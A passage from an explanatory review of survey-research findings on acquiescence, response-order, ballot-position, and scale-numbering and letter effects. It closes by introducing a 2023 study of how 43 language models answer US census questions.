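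If personality were the main cause, sociable and cooperative people should agree more, and they do, but only slightly. Some studies found that yes-sayers were also more likely to conform to other people's views or comply with requests, but more found no link. If people agree out of deference, those of lower social status should agree more, and about half the studies found that they do.

The predictions of satisficing have more support. People agree more when they are tired, when questions are difficult and when experimenters have encouraged them to guess. People with weaker cognitive skills and those who dislike thinking also agree more. Yes-sayers are more likely to take other shortcuts, such as giving every item in a list the same rating. Studies of response times, and of the thoughts reported while answering, support the idea that people look first for reasons to agree.

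Telephone surveys produce more acquiescence than in-person interviews. Politeness alone does not easily explain this, since it should be harder to disagree with someone in the same room. Krosnick suggests that people feel more accountable in person and so take more care.

But if satisficing explains acquiescence, people should also agree more when they care little about a topic or are unsure of their opinion, and the studies Krosnick reviews did not find this. This counts against the explanation, because lack of interest should be one of the main reasons people make little effort. Perhaps effort depends more on the person and the length of the interview than on interest in a particular question. Differences by education cannot easily show whether deference or satisficing is the cause. Less educated people may have both lower status and less practice with abstract questions, so both explanations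 predict that they will agree more.

### Asking for the answer directly

Whatever causes yes-saying, one remedy is to replace agree-disagree statements with item-specific questions, which offer answers that fit their subject. For example, instead of responding to "My overall health is excellent", people rate their health from "excellent" to "very bad".

Answers to item-specific questions are also easier to interpret. Someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or always happy and find "generally" too weak. The item-specific version would be a question about how often they are happy.

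Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, compared the two formats in four experiments on the European Social Survey. In each, everybody answered three questions in one format. About an hour later, random groups answered questions on the same three subjects in other formats. Using the correlations between all these answers, Saris and colleagues divided each answer into three parts:

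answer = h × (v × opinion + m × method) + error

"Method" is a person's habitual way of using a particular format, including acquiescence. Reliability (h²) is the share of the variance in answers that is not random error. Validity (v²) is the share of this reliable variance that comes from opinion, and the rest (m²) comes from method. Quality is reliability multiplied by validity, which gives the share of all the variance in answers that comes from opinion.

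One question asked whether family doctors treat patients as equals. The agree-disagree form with the word "usually" had an average reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.68, which gives a quality of 0.40. The item-specific form, which ran from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", had a quality of 0.76. The table shows the range of average quality in each experiment.

| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree-disagree or true-false |
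|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Admitting immigrants | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The table leaves out a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was 0.21 in the item-specific form, compared with 0.48 in the agree-disagree form with "usually". Saris and colleagues think most people did not know the answer, in which case better options would not help them.

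Low validity can also create correlations between unrelated opinions. On the two "usually" questions about doctors in the table, reliability was 0.59 and the method shares were 0.32 and 0.38. Even if the two opinions were unrelated, the shared format would produce a correlation of 0.59 × √(0.32 × 0.38), or about 0.21. A longer agree-disagree scale did not solve the problem in the experiment on the effects of immigration, where the 11-point version had lower quality than the five-point one.

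The comparison was sometimes slightly unfair to the agree-disagree format. In the experiment on admitting immigrants, the item-specific questions had a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 when everyone answered them in the main interview, but only 0.76 to 0.77 when one group answered them again later. The later figures are the better comparison because the agree-disagree questions also came later. Using them reduces the item-specific format's advantage from nearly 0.4 to about 0.25. The content also differed, because the item-specific questions asked how many immigrants the country should allow in, while the statements said it should allow "more". Someone who wanted to keep a generous policy unchanged could therefore answer "many" to the question but disagree with the statement.

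The method share also includes effects other than acquiescence. Some people may use "strongly agree" to express certainty, and others to describe something extreme. But for a researcher choosing a format, the size of the error matters more than its cause, and the item-specific questions did better in nearly every country. The American National Election Study had adopted item-specific questions by the time *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) appeared.

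### Belief in conspiracies and false claims

Yes-saying distorts a poll most when few people hold the belief in question. Suppose that 5% of the public believe a conspiracy theory and that 10% of everyone else will agree with any statement. The poll will show 14.5% agreeing with the theory, and about two-thirds of them will not believe it.

Hill and Roberts found 28 studies that had asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement, and 27 of them used agree-disagree, yes-no or true-false answers. In their own experiments, reversing the wording reduced the measured belief that Donald Trump had refused, in the third presidential debate of 2016, to say whether he would concede if he lost, from 53% of Americans to 32%. It also reduced recorded support for the view that regular people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes count correctly, from 24% to 12%.

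Those questions about violence ran in December 2020, just after a disputed election. In *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, Hill suspects that the result might have been smaller at a calmer time. The largest gap on a rumour, 43 points, came from Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad. They had probably given the matter little thought, which fits the idea that people agree when they are unsure. But a question about government planning of the September 11 attacks gave a gap of 12.5 points in the opposite direction.

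Yes-saying can also exaggerate political divisions. People were more likely to believe false news stories that suited their politics, but for the most widely reported of these, the relationship was 45% weaker when the wording was reversed. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among people with strong ideologies. Satisficing doesn't easily explain this, because someone with firm political views should have less need to fall back on agreement.

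Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated respondents, as earlier researchers had, but their result depended on a coding error. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105, a code for missing information, and they had analyzed it as a real value. When they removed those values in a correction published in January 2025, more educated respondents appeared to acquiesce more.

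Cruz and colleagues investigated this in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the original survey platform and 3,036 from a more carefully run panel. People who reported more education again showed more acquiescence on the original platform, but education made no difference on the panel. Cruz and colleagues concluded that inattentive and dishonest respondents had produced the puzzling result, and that attention checks alone could not screen them out.

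On the original platform, two wordings of a question about a rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, gave results nearly 25 points apart among people who claimed a postgraduate degree. The better panel showed no significant gap at any level of education. Some of what looks like yes-saying by educated people may therefore come from people who clicked through the survey and also lied about their degrees. However, the better panel also didn't show the traditional pattern, in which less educated people agree more.

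### Surveys with little sign of yes-saying

Schuman and Presser called their chapter on the subject "The Acquiescence Quagmire". According to Effortmark, they had found the effects much less clear-cut than the literature suggested.

*Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?* (Sadurska, 2021) reports a study by the website Clearer Thinking that found very little acquiescence. In the study, 703 Americans took a personality test anonymously, answering on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Their average answer was 0.34, partly because people agreed more with flattering descriptions of themselves than with unflattering ones. After allowing for this, Sadurska estimated the remaining tendency to agree at 0.2, or about 3% of the scale's length.

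The test also contained 15 pairs of opposites, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies". These pairs are a better test of acquiescence, because someone who answers both members of a pair consistently should average about zero. The average across these 30 items was only 0.03. However, the published averages for the desirable and undesirable halves are 0.12 and −0.9, which cannot combine to give 0.03, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

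Half of the participants saw the scale with "strongly agree" at the top, and the others saw it reversed. The two groups averaged 0.36 and 0.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sadurska took this as evidence against satisficing. It is evidence against people choosing the first acceptable option on the scale, but they could still look first for reasons to agree, wherever the word "agree" appears.

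Sadurska suggests that people feel less pressure to agree when no interviewer is present. That may be true, but Hill and Roberts also surveyed people online and found substantial acquiescence. The subject matter may be more important, as Peabody's comparison of the MMPI with the F scale suggested. People are surer of their own honesty than of what a politician said in a debate. An average near zero could also result from yes-sayers and nay-sayers cancelling each other out.

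### "Forbid" is not the same as "not allow"

Comparisons of opposite wordings are harder to interpret when the opposites differ in tone. In the best-known example, the pollster Elmo Roper asked in 1940 whether the United States should "forbid public speeches against democracy", and 54% said yes. When he asked whether it should "allow" them, 25% said yes, so 75% were against allowing them.

The flip-pair formulas give a misleading result here. Support for a ban was 0.54 when "yes" meant a ban and 0.75 when "no" meant a ban, a pull of −0.21. The wording is a more likely cause than a strong preference among Americans for saying no. "Forbid" sounds harsh, and many people may be reluctant to forbid a speech but also unwilling to approve of it.

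The difference in tone could even hide acquiescence. If yes-saying added five points to the "yes" answers in both versions, then without it 49% would have supported forbidding the speeches and 80% would have opposed allowing them. The true effect of the words would then be 31 points, which yes-saying would have reduced to the 21 points Roper recorded.

Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. Americans had become more tolerant, but the gap remained. Nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches, while only about 55% favoured allowing them. Questions about banning cigarette advertising on television showed a similar effect. But changing "abortion" to "ending a pregnancy" made no difference, although it also seems to alter the tone. In 2000 the Dutch researcher Bregje Holleman published further experiments on "forbid" and "allow", and found that people usually,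 but not always, treat them as more than simple opposites. Researchers therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount for tone and treat the rest as acquiescence.

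## Qualities in a child: how the order of a list changes what people choose

Reversing a list of options avoids the difficulty with "forbid" and "not allow", because every option keeps its wording. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tried this in 1984. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities in a child and asked which three were the most desirable. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) compared 905 people who saw the usual order, which began with good manners, with 446 who saw the reverse. The table shows how many people put each of eight qualities among their three.

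| Quality | Place, usual order | Place, reversed order | Chosen, usual order | Chosen, reversed order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is neat and clean | 4 | 10 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 4 | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
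| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

People chose the six qualities at the ends of the list an average of 11.6 percentage points more often when those qualities appeared near the start. Moving from tenth place to fourth did not make people choose cleanliness or responsibility more often, so most of the advantage seems to come from being in the first three places. Honesty was the most popular quality in both groups, but when the list was reversed, good manners fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity and consideration rose from sixth to third.

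The interviewers then asked which three qualities were least important, and the order made almost no difference to the answers. Krosnick and Alwin point out that people now had three fewer qualities to choose from and had already been through the list.

The survey did not assign the two orders entirely at random, and the people who saw the usual order were better educated. This difference in education probably made some of the order effects look smaller than they were. Better-educated Americans tend to value independent thinking over conformity, so they would be less inclined to choose good manners, which came first on their list, and more inclined to choose curiosity, which was near the end.

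The order also tended to matter more for people with less education and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had no college education and scored 6 or less on a ten-word vocabulary test with people who had been to college and scored 7 or more. The order significantly changed the popularity of all six qualities at the ends of the list in the first group, but of only one in the second. Unequal group sizes account for part of this contrast, but for four of the six qualities the shift was substantially larger in the first group.

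Sociologists often use these answers to place people on a scale from valuing self-direction to valuing conformity. Each quality was related to this scale in the same way in both orders, so the list measured the same underlying value. But the scale's correlation with income was −0.27 in the usual order and −0.46 in the reverse, a difference just short of statistical significance. The order is therefore a greater problem when reporting how many Americans prize good manners than when studying the broader value, but researchers can't ignore it in either case.

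### Why reading and listening should have opposite effects

Krosnick and Alwin had predicted that people would favour the early options on a printed card. A reader considers the first quality with no other options in mind yet. As with agree-disagree statements, people look first for reasons in favour, so the reader soon thinks of some. That quality may then become the standard for judging the next ones. By the end of the list, the reader is occupied with earlier options and has less room for new thoughts.

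Satisficing adds to the advantage of options near the top of the list, since the reader can stop after finding three acceptable answers. Stopping early is easiest when the list is long and most of the options are good, as with desirable qualities in a child.

When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the listener can't control the pace. Each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the previous one, until the interviewer reaches the last option and waits. The listener has the most time to think about that one, and again mostly finds reasons to choose it. The last option is also the freshest in short-term memory.

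Memory makes the prediction less clear for long spoken lists. The first few items are the most likely to enter long-term memory, so a listener may remember both ends of the list better than the middle. With only two options, the listener has little to forget, so any preference for the second more likely comes from the time available to think about it.

### Telephone polls and eye movements

In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction for spoken questions using 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each experiment reversed the order of two options.

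On average, an option was 2.19 percentage points more popular when it came last than when it came first. If opinion were evenly divided, each option would get about 51% in last place and 49% in first. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments and the first option in 1.8%, while the other 79% showed no significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction at the usual threshold, so there may have been no real primacy effects.

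The average advantage of the last option was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had finished but not gone to college, and 0.57 among those with some college education. Age made no meaningful difference: the effect was 2.07 points among older people and 2.21 among younger ones. Working memory declines sharply after about 65, so if forgetting the first option were the main cause, older people should have shown a larger effect.

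Effort seems to matter more. The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand or the options were full sentences. It also grew by about 0.03 points for every earlier question in the interview, or 1.5 points over 50 questions, as it would if people were getting tired. However, Holbrook and colleagues found no such increase among surveys with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

They also examined when people start to think about their answer. Listeners who hear a question that begins "Which of the following" know to wait for the options. But a listener may start answering "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" after the first sentence, and then accept the first option that fits. The recency effect was 1.5 points smaller for questions of this second kind, and 4.5 points smaller among the least educated.

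Interview recordings gave this explanation some support. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of a Clinton-style question, compared with 0.32 seconds between the options of a question asked in a single sentence. But the recordings covered only one question of each type, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded respondents' eye movements during a web survey. Respondents looked longer at the first few options than at those near the end, and tended to choose the early ones whatever they contained, a pattern called a primacy effect. Many also didn't read definitions that were a click away. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, credit this work with showing that an eye-tracker can detect primacy effects.

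The eye movements fit the idea that late options get less thought, but they do not prove that attention determines the choice, because people may also look longer at an option once they have decided to choose it. The comparison between reading and listening is also inconclusive. People in the 1984 survey chose from 13 printed qualities, while Gallup's respondents chose from two spoken options, so the studies differed in more than how the options were presented. A stricter test would give similar people the same list, either printed or read aloud.

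### Ballot papers as a field test

Ballots are printed lists, so if the explanation for printed lists is right, the candidate listed first should gain votes. The gain should be larger in contests for minor offices, where voters often know little about the candidates.

Most early studies could not properly test the effect of ballot position, because they compared candidates at the top of alphabetical ballots with candidates lower down. People tend to like their own initials, and surnames from the first half of the alphabet are more common, so candidates with those surnames might get more votes wherever they were listed. In the 1996–97 telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, surnames from the first half of the alphabet filled 655 pages, compared with 374 for the second half. To separate the effect of position from the effect of names, researchers need to compare the same candidate's votes in different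 places on the ballot.

Ohio rotated the order of candidates' names between precincts, the small areas in which votes are counted. The first precinct on the official list had the candidates in alphabetical order. In each later precinct, the top name moved to the bottom, and the cycle began again once every candidate had been first. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, used this system to study 118 races in three large counties in 1992. They measured each candidate's gain by comparing precincts that listed the candidate first with those that listed the candidate last.

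This comparison works only if the groups of precincts are alike. Miller and Krosnick tested for differences in size, registration and turnout, and found two significant differences in 159 tests, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance. The rotation may have matched the groups better than a random draw would, because it assigned neighbouring entries on the official list to different groups in turn.

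The order of names had a significant effect in 57 of the 118 races, or 48%, and nearly always helped the candidates near the top. Where the effect was significant, being listed first instead of last gained a candidate an average of 2.33 percentage points. That average overstates the typical advantage because it leaves out races without a significant effect. In the two-candidate races without a significant effect, the first name still did better three-quarters of the time, but by an average of only 1.14 points.

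The effect was about 1.3 points larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and smaller in races that newspapers had covered more. It was also larger in Franklin County, where exit polls suggested that voters were less educated than in the other two counties. These results fit the idea that people rely on order when they know little else about the candidates.

The effect was smaller in the later races, even though voters should be more tired by the end of a long ballot and so more likely to take the first name. Miller and Krosnick suggest that tired voters may have started choosing at random instead, though they had no direct evidence of this.

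### Races in which first place is worth little

California has used a lottery to order candidates on the ballot since 1975. Officials draw the 26 letters at random, one at a time, to make a new alphabet. For statewide offices, this alphabet sets the order in the first of 80 districts, and the top name moves to the bottom in each subsequent district. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002.

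There is only one draw per election, so a single race can give a misleading result. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy calculated in 2003 that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was over nine points higher where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in every seventh district, or only 11 or 12 districts. These happened to contain more registered Republicans than the districts where he was listed last. The order of names can't have caused that difference, because people had registered before the election. When Ho and Imai compared the districts where Bush was listed first with all the others, the gain fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

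Combining many elections reduces this problem, because each has its own draw. Across all the general elections, being listed first raised Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and lowered Republicans' by 0.06, with margins of error of about one point. An advantage of half a point is still possible, but two or three points is implausible. Minor-party candidates typically gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, a considerable gain for a candidate who might win only 1% of the vote.

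In primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party, Democrats listed first gained 1.89 points and Republicans listed first gained 2.16. Candidates listed first for state head of education, the only nonpartisan office, gained 1.95 points in general elections and 3.44 in primaries. Either the missing party labels or the job's low profile could explain this result.

The Ohio results conflict with these less than they seem to. Neither Bill Clinton nor the elder George Bush gained significantly from being listed first in any of the three Ohio counties. The two main candidates for the US Senate did, but only in Franklin County. But MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, reported an advantage for first-listed candidates, with evidence from general elections as well as primaries, and from ballots that arrange the candidates by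 party. Party labels may therefore not always remove the effect.

Researchers disagree less about contests in which party labels don't help voters choose. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary and found that candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in 71 of 79 contests. In seven of those 71, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.

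In *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, Firoozi and Carney (2025) examined 23,000 nonpartisan local elections in California. Being listed first on the ballot gave candidates an average advantage of 1.51 points. The advantage was almost zero in elections for mayor, but up to four points in elections for posts such as public finance officer.

Their study also found that on California ballots, which show candidates' occupations, first place helped educators running for education posts nearly twice as much as it helped other candidates for those posts. If voters had simply ticked the top name, first place would have helped both groups equally. The difference suggests that some voters read down the list until they reach someone who seems qualified, as we would expect if they were satisficing.

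But on ballots with five or more names, the last candidate also gained, about half as much as the first. Krosnick and Alwin's account of printed lists doesn't easily explain this, and Ho and Imai had found little sign of it in statewide races. Perhaps some voters glance at both ends of a long list and skip the middle.

### What a random order repairs

A random order can make a contest fair in two ways. In California's local elections, one draw sets the order for everyone. Each candidate has the same chance of coming first, but whoever comes first has the advantage on every ballot. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) estimate in *Alphabet Soup* that first place raises the chance of winning by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 for white men. The other way is to vary the order between voters, so that candidates share the advantage within the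 same contest. Survey researchers can do this by drawing a new order for each respondent.

Suppose 100 people choose between options A and B on a printed form. Eighty have a considered opinion, and they prefer A by 48 to 32, or 60% to 40%. The other 20 take whichever option comes first. If A always comes first, it wins by 68 to 32. If B always comes first, it wins by 52 to 48. If half the people see each order, A wins by 58 to 42.

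The 20 who took the first option now divide equally, so neither option gains from its place, but the public looks more evenly divided than the 60 to 40 split among people with an opinion. The individual answers of those 20 are still as uninformative as before. Krosnick and Alwin made this point about randomising the list of children's qualities, which turns the order effect into random error but leaves each person's answer distorted.

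That error can affect comparisons between groups. Suppose the 100 people in the example are all less educated, and better-educated people divide 60 to 40 whatever the order. If A always comes first, the two groups appear to differ by eight points in their support for A. Randomising the order reduces this apparent difference to two points. Random error also tends to weaken correlations between answers.

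Rotation also changes each option's position while keeping most of its neighbours the same, which is another weakness. With three candidates, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose some voters choose the first acceptable name, and find A and C acceptable but not B. They will choose A on the first ballot and C on the other two, so C gets twice as many of their votes as A just because C follows B in the rotation. Using all six possible orders would divide these votes equally between A and C.

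Researchers can't shuffle every list. A scale from "excellent" to "very bad" makes sense only in sequence, so the most they can do is reverse it for half the sample. If they record which order each person saw, they can estimate the size of the effect, but they can't tell whose answers it changed.

Individual answers improve only if people consider more of the options. Krosnick and Alwin suggested shortening the list and warning people that the question needs extra concentration, though they had not tested either idea. Holbrook and colleagues recommended simpler wording and shorter questionnaires as well as rotating the options. In 2007 they noted that Gallup already rotated its options but that the vast majority of survey organisations did not.

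## Numbers and letters on answer scales: do people prefer "1" or "A"?

The points on a rating scale have to stay in order, but the designer decides which end comes first and which number goes beside each point. In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, tested whether the numbers matter. Interviewers asked 1,032 adults "How successful have you been in life, so far?" and showed them a card with an 11-point ladder. The bottom always meant "not at all successful" and the top "extremely successful". Some people, chosen at random, saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw them numbered from −5 to +5.

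Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of people chose one of the six lowest points when these were numbered 0 to 5, but only 13% did when they were numbered −5 to 0. When both scales were scored from 0 to 10, the average rating was 6.4 on the scale that started at 0 and 7.3 on the one that started at −5.

### What a minus sign adds

Of the six lowest points, only 0 had no minus sign, yet just 9% of people chose it, compared with 20% when the same middle point was numbered 5. A dislike of giving themselves a negative score may explain part of the difference between the scales, but unless people also found 0 unflattering, something besides the minus signs was affecting them.

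Schwarz and colleagues think people used the numbers to work out what the words meant. "Not at all successful" suggests a lack of success when it labels the 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, but outright failure when it labels −5. Someone without great successes or failures in life might therefore choose a low number on the first scale and a middle one on the second.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, 101 German students filled in an anonymous questionnaire about their own or their parents' lives. They rated their own success at 7.4 on the ladder with negative numbers and 6.0 on the other, and their parents' success at 8.1 and 7.0. Ratings of childhood happiness shifted in the same way. The effect of the numbers did not differ significantly between the students' own lives and their parents', though it should have been larger for their own if they had been trying to look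 good.

In the second experiment, 22 students interpreted a stranger's answers, which almost entirely removed the motive to look good. They read that a man had rated his satisfaction with his health one point above the bottom of the scale. On average, they guessed that he had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month when that point was numbered 1, and 2.2 times when it was numbered −4. The sample was tiny, but a similar question about failed exams gave a similar result.

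In *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, Schwarz et al. (1994) found that Germans rated politicians more favourably on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. This happened by telephone as well as by mail, so the numbers can affect ratings even when people don't see them.

Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to use 0 to 10 for the amount of a single quality, and negative and positive numbers for a choice between opposites, such as cutting or raising defence spending. Their results also complicate any test of label preference, because changing only the numbers may change the question. A shift in the answers therefore does not show that people prefer one number to another.

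### Which end comes first

Scale direction is the order in which the points appear, for example from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or the reverse. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* reports that in every study that found a significant effect of direction, answers moved towards the end that came first. The review also lists six studies that found no significant effect.

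*The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (Yan, Cernat and Keusch, 2025) describes a Dutch web survey that asked 3,007 people 15 questions about mindfulness and politics. The researchers varied the scale's direction, length and verbal labels, and whether it measured agreement or frequency. On a range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most agreement or the highest frequency, the average answer was 0.567 when the high end came first and 0.551 when it came last. On a seven-point scale, the difference is about a tenth of a point. The options ran down the screen, so a preference for the left side cannot explain it.

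The effect appeared on seven-point scales but not on five-point ones, as in two earlier experiments. When 2,740 people answered again a month later, direction still had an effect, but it no longer depended significantly on the length of the scale.

Half of these people now saw the scale reversed, so Yan and colleagues could estimate how much direction affected individual answers. Direction accounted for about 9% of the variance on the mindfulness questions and 3% on the political ones. The small shift in the average could not produce that much variance, so direction must affect some people more than others, or shift their answers in different ways.

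Satisficing could explain direction effects, but Yan and colleagues cite research in which people likely to take shortcuts showed no larger effects than others. Another possibility is anchoring, in which people start from the first point and adjust until the answer seems acceptable, often stopping too soon. Anchoring could also explain why direction effects favour the start of a scale even in telephone interviews, although people tend to favour the end of a spoken list of unrelated options.

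### Left side or first read?

On a horizontal scale in English, the first option is also the leftmost. MeasuringU's *Survey Respondents Prefer the Left Side of a Rating Scale* describes an experiment in which more students agreed that their college had an excellent reputation when "strongly agree" was on the left. The students may have favored the left side of the page or whatever they read first. Boise State University's *Design Surveys Using Evidence-Based Principles* adds that acquiescence and social desirability can also raise agreement on such a scale, because people see the agreeable answers first.

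Hebrew is read from right to left, so Hebrew readers can help show whether people favour the left side of a scale or the end they read first. Krebs and Bachner (2018), in *Effects of Rating Scale Direction Under the Condition of Different Reading Direction*, gave seven-point scales about work and competition to 250 students in Germany and 175 in Israel. Both groups gave slightly more positive answers when they read the positive end first, which for the Israelis was the right-hand end. The differences were between 0.08 and 0.16 points in Germany and between 0.02 and 0.41 in Israel. Only the largest of the six differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that reading order matters more than the side of the page.

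A visual test also suggests that a pull to the left isn't universal. In *Behavioural asymmetries on the greyscales task*, people who had grown up reading from left to right favoured the left side when judging shaded bars, while those who had grown up reading from right to left showed no significant bias. However, comparing shades of grey is a different task from answering a questionnaire.

### Why people might choose "1"

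Suppose a five-point scale has "strongly agree" on the left, numbered 1, and "strongly disagree" on the right, numbered 5. If more people than expected choose "1", they may be favouring the left side, the first option they read or the number itself. They may also be yes-saying, since "1" means agreement here. Others may choose "1" to disagree because they assume that higher numbers mean more agreement.

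Reversing the whole scale, numbers included, does not separate these explanations. If "strongly disagree" moves to the left and becomes 1, then "1" is still the leftmost option and the first one read. Krebs and Bachner's scales apparently had this limitation, with "1" always at the end people read first. The Dutch experiment did not vary the numbering separately from the direction either.

A crossed design would vary an option's position and its number independently by giving each of four randomly assigned groups a different version of the scale. The percentages in this example are invented.

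| Place of "strongly agree" | Number beside it | People who agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 5 | 50% |
| Right | 1 | 52% |
| Left | 1 | 60% |
| Left | 5 | 58% |

A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would see a ten-point difference but couldn't tell what caused it. All four rows are needed to separate the effect of place from that of number. Averaged over the numbers, agreement is 59% when "strongly agree" is on the left and 51% when it is on the right, so place makes a difference of eight points. Averaged over the places, agreement is 56% when "strongly agree" is numbered 1 and 54% when it is numbered 5, so the number makes a difference of two points.

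Misreading could still explain those two points. The researcher can check by also using a statement with the opposite meaning. Suppose 80% of people agree with the original statement, and a tenth of all respondents misread the scale and give the opposite answer whenever "1" means agreement. Recorded agreement will fall to 74%, as if people disliked "1". If 20% agree with the opposite statement, the same mistake will raise recorded agreement to 26%, as if they liked it. These errors cancel when the two results are averaged, whereas a real liking for "1" would raise agreement with both statements.

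Two more versions of the scale would complete the design. A vertical scale would still have a first option but no left side. A scale without numbers would help show whether "1" attracts people or "5" puts them off, since comparing the two numbers reveals only the difference in their appeal.

### Letters on cups of cola

Taste tests are a more direct way to study labels, because an experimenter can put the same drink in cups with different labels. Kaswell (2011) recounts that in 1948 the psychologists Pronko and Bowles asked students to identify colas in glasses marked W, X, Y and Z, and that critics objected mostly to the labels.

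Letter preference became a commercial issue when Coca-Cola and Pepsi publicised rival taste tests that used glasses marked with letters such as M and Q. Pepsi announced that even Coke drinkers preferred Pepsi. Coca-Cola replied that the letter on its own glass had negative associations. It also reported a test in which people preferred one glass of Coke to another that differed only in its mark, though it had an obvious interest in that result. In 1977 Kenneth Coney discussed the dispute in a paper that described letter preference as a special case of order bias. An experimenter may well serve M before Q, which would make the effect of the letter hard to separate from the effect of serving order.

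Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks published a clearer test in 1983. They gave 60 people the same cola in two cups, one marked L and the other S. According to Psychological Review's *The taste test and confounding variables*, the tasters "overwhelmingly" said the cola in cup S was better, whether both cups held Coke or both held Pepsi. A psychology lecturer later spent nearly ten years asking 100 to 250 undergraduates a year which of the two letters they preferred, and more than 70% consistently chose S.

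S comes after L in the alphabet, so these results don't suggest a general preference for earlier letters. The tasters may have liked the letter itself or something it suggests. On a cup, S and L may bring to mind small and large. Because the colas were identical, even a slight preference between the letters could have decided their answers. The letter would probably matter less if the drinks tasted clearly different.

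The code on a product can even change what people experience. *The Role of Consumer Studies in Research* describes a test of powders in boxes marked only with a letter. If the letter looked the same upside down, as H and S do, people more often opened the box at the bottom. The finer particles had settled there, so these people got a different impression of the powder.

Not every test of codes has found an effect. In *An Evaluation of the Methods Used in Designing and Analyzing Consumer Preference*, Marquardt (1964) recommended symbols such as an ampersand or a percent sign because they imply no order. A test with a consumer panel in Michigan found no preference among four such symbols or among four positions on the answer card.

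### The case for "1" itself

People have favourite letters and numbers, but these differ from person to person. In 1985 the Belgian psychologist Jozef Nuttin reported that people especially like the letters in their own names. Futility Closet's *The Name-Letter Effect* (2018) notes that researchers have since found the same preference in dozens of studies, across 15 countries and four alphabets. The letter A could therefore be popular on average because it is common in names, rather than because it comes first in the alphabet.

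People also tend to favour the number of the day of the month they were born on. This can't explain a widespread preference for "1", because only about one birthday in thirty falls on the first.

There is very little evidence that people prefer the digit 1 for its own sake. *The Role of Consumer Studies in Research* advises product testers not to use A, X or 1 as codes, but gives no figures showing that people favour them. The cola experiments compared letters, and the experiments on scale direction did not separate the effect of the digit 1 from the effect of being listed first. Schwarz and colleagues showed that numbers can change answers considerably, but they do so by changing what the options seem to mean. Some language models do tend to choose "A" or "1", but these studies give little reason to think that they learned this from a similar human habit.

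## The US census questionnaire put to 43 language models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, an early test of whether language models favour "A", Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million Americans. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

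Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the census to test a method other researchers were already using, which was to compare models' answers with opinion polls to find out whose views the models reflected. A language model has no sex, income or health insurance, so none of its answers could be correct. The census still suits this test because the way people's answers split varies so much between questions. People divide almost evenly on sex, while most say they have not given birth in the past year.

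Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers took each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the letters. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly a model spread its answers. This is 0 when one option gets all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. On a two-option question, a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

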